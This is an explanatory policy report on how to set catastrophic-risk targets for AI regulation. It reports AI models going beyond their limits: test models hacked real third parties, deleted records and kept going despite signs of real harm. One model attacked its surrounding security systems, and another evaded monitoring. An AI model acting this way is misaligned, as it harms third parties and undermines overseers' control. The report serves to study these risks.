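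The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, then tested Astra and its successor on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Earlier networks of this kind had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but Zero Energy did not, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building it, and both models solved it every time they completed a run:

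| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The improvement was fast, as no model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network before April.

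The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also turned off the model's safeguards, which an outside attacker would first have to defeat. But an attacker who had such a model without safeguards could make almost 6,000 attempts for a million dollars, at the median cost per run.

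After breaking into a company, an attacker would also need to take several more steps to cause a catastrophe. The damage depends on what the company does and what the attacker does once inside. Cyberattacks can cause more than $1 billion of damage without any AI. The NotPetya malware caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, but it spread through the networks of many companies. The simulation had only one network to attack, and nobody depended on it.

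### What attackers were doing in November

Actual attackers have been using AI in less impressive ways. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Their tools exploited known weaknesses and did nothing a typical attacker couldn't do, but they worked faster, more cheaply and without getting tired. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

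The attacks did modest harm. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some caused downtime and others gave the attackers access they could use later. The AI tools used are easy to detect for now, which suggests that the lack of a security team in AISI's test may have affected the result.

Official evidence can lag behind events. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that three weeks before the NCSC's announcement, software companies were already fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. The NCSC later dated the rise in attacks to September.

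### Models that attacked real companies

The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, happened during a hacking test of an unmonitored OpenAI model. No one is known to have been hurt, and OpenAI's September account contains no evidence of damage anywhere near $1 billion.

OpenAI counts this kind of event, in which a model acts without authorisation although no user wants to do harm, as one of two ways a model could cause severe cyber harm. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar considered the breach more of a containment failure than a new kind of attack, and argued that long-established security practices still determine the outcome of such cases.

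OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs, and it reported three incidents on 30 July. It later found a fourth and assessed all four in September. In each case, testers had instructed a Claude model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the model connected.

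- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
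- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into third parties' systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first judged these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. After further analysis, it identified two forms of misalignment. One was recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

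Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. When researchers reran parts of its attack with clearer signs that the targets were real, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, and it was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that it wasn't. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

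Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide their actions, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. It concluded that the incidents were serious but not a new kind of misalignment. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by AISI. In that test, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

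### Three tests

The table below shows whether each event caused more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, whether it would trigger a high capability threshold, and whether someone focused on extinction would learn much from it. The capability threshold used for every cyber event is OpenAI's Critical threshold, even when the event involved another company's model.

| Event | 50 casualties or $1 billion? | Capability threshold? | Informative about extinction? |
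|---|---|---|---|
| Novice laboratory trial | No | Not by itself, since it found no clear uplift | Slightly; it concerns misuse by beginners |
| OpenAI's evaluation of Astra | No | Yes | Yes; a takeover would probably require hacking |
| AISI's network test | No; the network was simulated | Yes, according to AISI | Yes, for the same reason |
| AI-assisted attacks since September | None known | No; known weaknesses and common tools | Barely; people chose to attack |
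| Hugging Face breach | No | Not from one breach | Yes; the developer had underestimated the model |
| Mythos 5 | No | Not from this attack | Yes; it continued despite signs of real harm |
| Opus 4.7 | No | No | Somewhat; it assumed it had permission |
| Internal research model | No | Not from this attack | Yes; it usually continued in reruns |
| Early Opus 4.6 | No | No | Somewhat; Anthropic has studied it less |

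The harm that occurred in these nine events is a poor measure of how dangerous they were, because it depended partly on luck. All nine look the same by that measure, but if the company that Opus 4.7 mistook for its target had been a hospital, deleting records could have injured patients. California's incident rules mostly depend on harm that has already occurred, so they would probably have missed most of these cases.

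A capability threshold does distinguish between the events, but it measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Astra is a better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, and of the two, OpenAI rated only Astra Critical. But when OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Astra should be the greater concern for someone worried about criminals, but a person worried about loss of control might find the older, weaker model's behaviour more alarming.

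Astra's zero result is only limited reassurance, because a model that is good at recognising tests could behave well in them for that reason. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that its newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. It is therefore unclear what they would do in a real system.

The Mythos 5 case also suggests that monitoring can fail in ways that neither a casualty figure nor a hacking score would measure. Anthropic checked whether several of its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it had reported in July. One new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the incident as having no real stakes. OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control, which consider whether monitoring still works,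 come closest to covering this risk.

Sceptics about extinction can fairly reply that the models were only trying to finish the tasks they had been given, which is very different from attempting to take over. But a system can kill people while pursuing a goal someone else gave it, so the same behaviour matters to people who prioritise preventing mass casualties. Yudkowsky and Soares would also doubt that the incidents are good evidence about extinction, but because they expect a system strong enough to defeat humanity to behave differently from these models.

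The disagreement is reversed for the attacks that the NCSC described. They fall below any high capability threshold and provide almost no evidence about a takeover, but they are the only events in the table in which people set out to harm real victims. The forecasters surveyed in 2026 most often expected the first AI disaster with 50 deaths to come from cyberattacks or from errors in critical infrastructure. An attacker using an ordinary model could cause such a disaster at a hospital that has neglected its software.

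Incident counts are also a poor guide to how often models would behave this way. The three cases in Anthropic's first report involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But in a simulated task that could be solved only by going outside its permitted limits, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The low overall rate may mainly reflect how rarely the models were in such a situation. The rate also depends on how well a company searches. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which the company found only in August.

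## Can either target be turned into a rule that can be checked?

To enforce a target, a regulator needs a defined outcome, a limit on the probability that society will tolerate, a way to estimate that probability, and someone accountable for exceeding the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation rule that comes close to having all four. Under the rule, the probability of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Manufacturers estimate the probability by testing parts and working out how they could fail together, and the regulator can refuse to certify their aircraft.

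Neither of the targets for AI meets all four requirements:

| Requirement | Casualty thresholds in American state laws | Preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Defined outcome | Yes | Yes for extinction, but people dispute what counts as permanent disempowerment |
| Tolerable probability | No number | No agreed number |
| Way to estimate it | Partly, from past attacks, trials and forecasts | Forecasts, which can differ by a factor of 170 |
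| Someone accountable | The developer, mainly for its documents and reports | Nobody, unless the rule applies before the event |

The most serious gap in the casualty laws is that they don't specify how likely the harm must be. The laws are supposed to make companies act before an attack, when there is only a risk to assess, but a regulator can count 51 victims only afterward.

### The British limit for industrial accidents

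Other industries have limits that combine a death toll with a probability. The best known comes from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

Engineers use an F-N curve to check a site against such a limit. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. One line shows the site's estimated frequencies and another shows the highest tolerable ones. If the site's line is above the limit at any point, the operator has to make large accidents rarer or less deadly.

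HSE based its figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The figure therefore reflects what one government accepted in one place. HSE calls its criteria guidelines and warns that this one may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. An AI catastrophe differs from a factory explosion at least as much as those do.

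HSE also does not strictly enforce the limit. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, HSE's policy is not to force companies to reduce risk where the only problem is the risk of many deaths at once, but to ask them to make reasonably cheap improvements voluntarily. HSE once estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit.

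### Extending the limit to everyone

HSE's criterion is a single point on the graph. A common way to extend it is to draw a straight line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so that accidents that kill ten times as many people have to be ten times rarer:

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)

A slope of −1 corresponds to a tail exponent of 1 in the power laws for wars and epidemics, so each tenfold range of death tolls contributes equally to expected deaths. Someone who thinks large disasters are worse than their death tolls suggest, as Parfit thought extinction was, would want a steeper line.

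| Deaths | Highest tolerable yearly frequency, slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 128 billion billion |

Nobody could verify the limit in the last row. If a type of accident has not happened in T years, we can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about 3/T per year. Confirming a limit of 1 in 5,000 would take 15,000 accident-free years at one site, or about 11 years at 1,400 similar sites. Confirming 1 in 800 billion would take 2.4 trillion years, about 170 times the age of the universe.

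Engineers often estimate very low probabilities by multiplying larger ones. Four independent safeguards that each fail one time in 1,000 would all fail together one time in a trillion, which is within the limit. But the calculation might be wrong, for instance because one flaw disables all four. If there is a one in a million chance of such a mistake, and the yearly risk would then be 1 in 1,000, this possibility alone contributes a yearly risk of one in a billion, 800 times the limit. No one can justify putting the chance of error in an argument about AI as low as one in a million. The natural risk of extinction probably exceeds the limit too, since the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs struck only 66 million years ago.

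HSE also sets limits on the risk to each person. It considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 too high for members of the public who have it imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, companies have to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. That risk is tolerable under HSE's limits for individuals if developers do everything reasonable to reduce it, but it is about 40 million times too high under the extended F-N line.

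The two limits differ because the F-N line was meant for one factory. It holds F × N at 0.01, however many people are in danger. That is sensible for a chemical plant, whose benefits don't grow with the number of people living nearby. AI could benefit most of the people it endangers, so a regulator might reasonably tolerate more than 1 in 800 billion. But some estimates of the danger exceed both limits. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade comes to about 1% a year, 100 times the highest risk that HSE would let anyone impose on the public.

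### Numerical limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues examined whether AI companies and regulators should adopt limits of this kind, which they call risk thresholds. For example, a risk threshold might allow the probability of criminals using a model to do a certain amount of damage to rise by no more than a certain number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly concern the harm, but they are much harder to apply because someone has to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. Companies would use computing power, which is the easiest of the three to measure but the least closely related to risk, only to identify models that deserve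 a closer look.

A made-up example shows how a risk threshold could be converted into a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Ten groups attempt such an attack each year, and each has a one in a million chance of success without AI. The yearly risk without AI is therefore about 1 in 100,000, so the model may at most double it, and the capability threshold is an uplift of 2 times. If 100 groups try, the threshold falls to 1.1 times. If only one does, it rises to 11 times.

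The answer therefore depends heavily on the number of attackers, which AI companies don't know. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have the intelligence about malicious groups, while companies know what their models can do. The uplift is also uncertain. In the largest public laboratory trial, the estimate for a typical task ranged from 0.74 to 2.6 times, which includes two of the three thresholds in the example.

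Koessler and colleagues still saw several advantages in setting a numerical limit on risk. It would let a company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units. Choosing the limit in advance would also make it harder to decide that the risk is acceptable once a profitable model is ready. But a company that can't move the limit has a reason to produce a low estimate instead. One remedy they suggested was asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that each has less influence over the total estimate.

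Copying a number from another industry would not settle where to set the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable yearly frequencies ranging from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. HSE's limit with a slope of −1 is ten times as permissive as the British transport figure, but it marks what is barely tolerable, not what is acceptable.

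A limit also has to be set for a particular unit, such as a site, a model or the whole industry. HSE's applies to each site, so if all 1,400 British sites were exactly at the limit, there would be a disaster with 50 deaths every three or four years on average. The median expert on the 2026 forecasting panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, or about 4% a year. That is 200 times HSE's limit if the whole AI industry counts as one site, but equal to the limit if the industry counts as 200 sites. If the limit applied to each model, the total risk could grow with every release.

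Later research has made more progress on estimating risks than on choosing limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. One breaks an attack into steps, has experts estimate how much an AI model helps with each, and calculates the expected yearly damage. The other uses a network of linked probabilities, including the chance that defences work, to estimate how likely AI-enabled cyberattacks are to cross a chosen limit. A result above the limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. But most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, one skilled attacker may do better at every step. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related.

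*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may produce a very broad range and no clear line. The EU's code of practice gives "X-Y%" as one possible format for a probability, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, but leaves the company to fill in the figures. Developers mostly avoid numbers too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers.

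*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has not accepted a limit, developers have been able to set thresholds that sound like established safety standards but that nobody can verify. This is a good reason for a public body to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to do this, and note that companies already make the same judgment implicitly whenever they release a model.

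### What casualty rules miss

Even a casualty rule that includes a probability would need a way to decide which deaths to attribute to AI. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the model, which is hard to determine when an attacker also used textbooks, search engines and other people's advice. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a rule might cover direct effects, such as a criminal's use of a model, but not indirect ones, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs. Records often don't help, since databases of software flaws typically don't include whether AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues expect attribution to get harder as attackers use AI routinely, because there will be fewer attacks without AI for comparison.

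Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide a growing danger. If each model may add 10% to the risk from the last, ten releases can raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level without any company breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline avoids it. OpenAI, for example, assesses biological weapons risk against the tools available in 2021.

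The single-incident rule in the American laws leaves out harm that builds up slowly, and so does an F-N curve. A faulty medical system that killed one patient a week would kill 52 people a year but would never appear in the part of the curve that covers incidents with 50 or more deaths. HSE deals with such cases by limiting the risk to each individual, and it sometimes acts even when the risk is below those limits. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain. HSE regards that level of risk as broadly acceptable, but it still took firm enforcement action where landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. The AI laws' definition of catastrophic risk has no equivalent of the individual limit.

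Casualty rules are weakest when nobody has died yet, as in the summer's break-ins by AI agents. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) recommends a confidential database of near misses, like aviation's, and laws that focus on observable failures. Kasirzadeh argues that societies may never agree on the probability of extinction but can still agree on standards for particular systems. This is true of many standards but less obviously true of expensive ones, since how long a company should delay a model depends partly on how bad people think the worst outcome could be.

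### Checking the steps before extinction

To be enforceable, a rule against extinction has to apply to something that happens earlier, such as an AI gaining an ability it would need to take over or a safeguard against takeover failing.

Capability limits, such as the Critical threshold that OpenAI applied to Astra, are the most developed of these rules. They depend on tests of what a model can do in a particular setting. Anyone relying on these tests has to assume that testers have found the model's full ability, that the model is not hiding any of it, and that the chosen abilities are the ones a catastrophe would need. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave no safety margin for improvements after the test. If the limit is set at the last safe level, a model that passes can become unsafe when someone later finds a better way to use it.

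Oversight tests measure whether people would notice a model doing something forbidden. Testers can have a model attempt sabotage many times, or insert examples of sabotage into the records, and count how often the monitoring system misses it. If the system catches all 3,000 attempts, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts of that kind. A laboratory can measure this probability in a reasonable time, but not the probability of extinction.

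The result applies to real attempts only if they resemble the test and the model does not recognise that it is being tested. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only while that reasoning is honest and legible. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, even as models might be getting safer in other ways. A new model could therefore pass a capability test more easily than earlier models but an oversight test less easily, or the reverse, so neither test can replace the other.

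### Safety cases

A safety case combines such results into an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a company might argue that it can safely use a new model for its own research because the model lacks the skills to disable its monitoring, and because the monitoring would catch it if it tried. Test results would support each reason, and a reviewer could challenge any of them. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain in this way why they think their systems are safe enough.

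This makes the company responsible for showing that a system is safe, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. Such proof would be very difficult for a danger without precedent. One case can also cover both targets, since the same document can address a terrorist's use of a model and the model's escape.

A safety case measures the quality of an argument, and its main assumption is that the argument includes everything important. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety, because the method was designed for mature technical systems whose hazards engineers understand. Jackson and colleagues add that safety cases are not meant to produce probabilities and need separate risk models for that. Some researchers want a case to show that the probability of catastrophe during a model's deployment is below an acceptable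 level. For extinction, that would bring back the problem of verifying a probability of 1 in 800 billion.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

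### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed that all frontier developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal therefore addresses permanent disempowerment without requiring anyone to estimate its probability.

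To compare models, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of n tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, the logarithm of perplexity is

−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and so on. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower scores are better. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal source code, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI used natural logarithms.

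In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text, and that other training methods mainly put it to use. If so, perplexity could reveal a jump in ability before anyone had designed a test for it. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing development, but thought it much better than computing power alone, because developers are also learning to get more from the same amount of computing.

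Perplexity has other limitations as a legal measure. A model's score depends on the text used to test it, and rivals can't fairly compare themselves on OpenAI's private code, so an independent body would have to keep a secret test text for all companies. A company can also make a model more dangerous by giving it better tools, without changing its score. A limit "relative to people" needs a human score, which is hard to get because people don't normally assign a probability to every possible next word.

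Anthropic's commitment is easier to check. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, on the same day, Amodei promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. An auditor could confirm the wait from dated records, but it reduces the risk only if people use the time to find and fix problems.

| Check | What it measures | What it assumes |
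|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | What a model can do in tests | The tests reveal its full ability and cover the abilities that matter |
| Test of oversight | How often people or monitors miss forbidden behaviour | Real attempts resemble those in the test |
| Safety case | Whether evidence supports an argument for safety | The argument leaves out no important danger |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts unseen text | Prediction tracks dangerous ability, and companies use comparable texts |
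| Waiting period | Time | People use it to make the next model safer |

OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to companies that exceeded it. The SAFE AI Act could fill some of these gaps in the United States, since it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Officials would then need a way to measure that growth, and perplexity is one possible measure. They would still have no authority over developers in other countries.

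## Safeguards that reduce both mass-casualty and extinction risk

A government can build defences without deciding whether they should target extinction. In September 2026 a reporter asked Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for artificial intelligence, about Coxon's extinction warning. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, reports that Narayan took the warning seriously and said countries have to "harden and build" their defences. But he was more concerned about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that go beyond their instructions. He thought it took several large leaps to argue from these dangers to an existential threat.

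Someone as worried about extinction as Hubinger could support the same defences for different reasons. A safeguard reduces both risks if it blocks a step that both kinds of catastrophe require, such as obtaining a pathogen or breaking into a network. How much it reduces each risk depends on how easily an attacker or an AI system could get around it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order custom DNA from companies online. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks on these orders. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and the company checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense. A terrorist with good instructions from an AI model would still need the DNA, and so would a misaligned AI system trying to start a pandemic. Screening would force the AI system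 to deceive or recruit someone with legitimate access.

The best evidence on the screening software comes from *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The team used freely available AI software to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. The screening tools could not reliably detect these versions. Before publishing, the team worked with the tools' makers to fix them, and the fixed tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would have worked.

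In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 of these designs into short pieces. Two of the four repaired tools still detected the pieces well, and the other two improved after upgrades. But the tools would fail if AI learned to design working proteins that barely resemble known ones. Screening would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no system that can do this is ready for use. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening will keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years but gradually become less effective as protein design improves.

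A more immediate problem is that screening rules leave out some buyers and machines. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that government scientists will test the screening systems, and that new machines for printing DNA in the laboratory will have to block unapproved jobs. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not cover privately funded buyers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a news report in *Science*, adds that it also leaves out printing machines that laboratories already own.

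*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened, and nine in ten of those would catch a given order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would face a 72% chance of detection, but one who knew which suppliers to avoid would face none. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want it to be hard to find out which suppliers are lax. The same weakness is a strong argument for a law that covers every supplier.

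Such a law has unusually wide support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did security experts from both American parties and companies that make DNA (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

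### Safeguards on models and their weights

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that check requests and answers, and ban suspicious users. These measures make it harder for an attacker to get expert help. They reduce extinction risk mainly by keeping that help from the few people who might want to kill everyone.

In early 2025 Anthropic reported that such checking programs had cut the success rate of automated attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. A determined person can still keep trying, and there are no public data on how many real attackers gave up. The checks also give no protection when a developer switches them off for internal tests, as happened before the Hugging Face breach. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, loses control of the safeguards, since anyone can retrain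 the model to stop refusing.

Protecting model weights from theft protects the other safeguards. It also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, a step in many takeover scenarios.

One way to slow the theft of an AI model is to limit how fast data can leave the data centre. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying it out would take 200 days, or 50 if the thief compressed it to a quarter of its size. The limit gives guards time to notice, but it would not stop a model that could change the limit, or a thief who carried out a hard drive. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in 2025. There is little public evidence about how well any company's security would hold up against a foreign intelligence service.

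### Outside tests and incident reports

Before a company releases a model, an independent tester can find out whether it would help someone make a weapon. The tester can also look for signs that the model deceives its overseers, which matters more for loss of control. The test for deception should come before the company uses the model to develop its successors, because waiting until release may be too late.

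The AI Security Institute's test of OpenAI's models showed that outsiders can check a developer's own rating, so governments need not rely on the company alone. But a test makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result. Narayan called testing "good but clearly insufficient".

Incident reports are useful mainly to other developers. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, for example, led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own within weeks. A legal duty to report may not work as well, because companies may report as little as the law allows.

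### Nuclear launch and crisis hotlines

In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that AI could help officers recognise faulty sensors but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat.

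Leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons to people stops a false alarm from automatically starting a nuclear war. It would also keep a misaligned system from launching the weapons itself. For someone focused on extinction, most of the benefit is indirect and depends on how a nuclear war would affect AI development.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, considers this only a starting point. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he warns that the greater danger may be AI shaping what commanders believe. Human control loses most of its protective value if a president orders a strike based on a model's false account of an attack. A stricter rule would require evidence that did not pass through the same AI system.

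Hotlines help after an incident, when one government needs to tell another that it did not intend an attack. In 1967, after Israel attacked an American ship, President Johnson used the line to Moscow to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the area. The crisis did not spread, though nobody knows whether it would have without the message. A hotline only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

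In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the AI channel was still only a plan on 10 November. The channel could be especially valuable if criminals, or an AI agent that nobody had told to attack, caused an incident that looked like a government's work.

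### Cleaner air, better masks and patched software

Screening and model safeguards are meant to prevent an attack. General defences limit the damage when prevention fails, and many of them work whether the attacker is a human or an AI.

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill airborne germs without anyone having to identify them first. During a 1941 measles outbreak in Philadelphia schools, about 13% of susceptible children in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with over half in classrooms without them. Later trials found smaller effects or none, probably because children also infected each other outside the classroom, for instance on school buses.

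Cleaner air can slow an epidemic a great deal even if it prevents only some infections. If each patient infects three others, the tenth round of infection contains about 59,000 people for every original case. If cleaner air halves the number of people each patient infects, the tenth round contains about 58. The epidemic still grows, but there is far more time to make a vaccine.

Well-fitting respirators save lives in an ordinary pandemic by protecting people who have to go to work. In a much worse one, protecting these workers might also keep power, water and food supplies running, so that fewer survivors of the disease die from losing them. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert whom 王 quotes, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

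Patching software closes known flaws to both criminals and misaligned AI agents. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, yet it disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts and led them to cancel thousands of appointments. Patches do less against a system like Astra, which can find flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and least against a superintelligence. Backups and manual controls matter more against such systems, because hacking can't easily shut down a hospital that can work without its network.

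### Two budgets

The choice of target affects spending only if it changes which measures a funder would buy. Suppose a funder has $4 billion for the next ten years and can spend up to $1 billion on each of eight measures. The funder could rank the measures either by expected deaths prevented among people now alive or by how much they reduce extinction risk.

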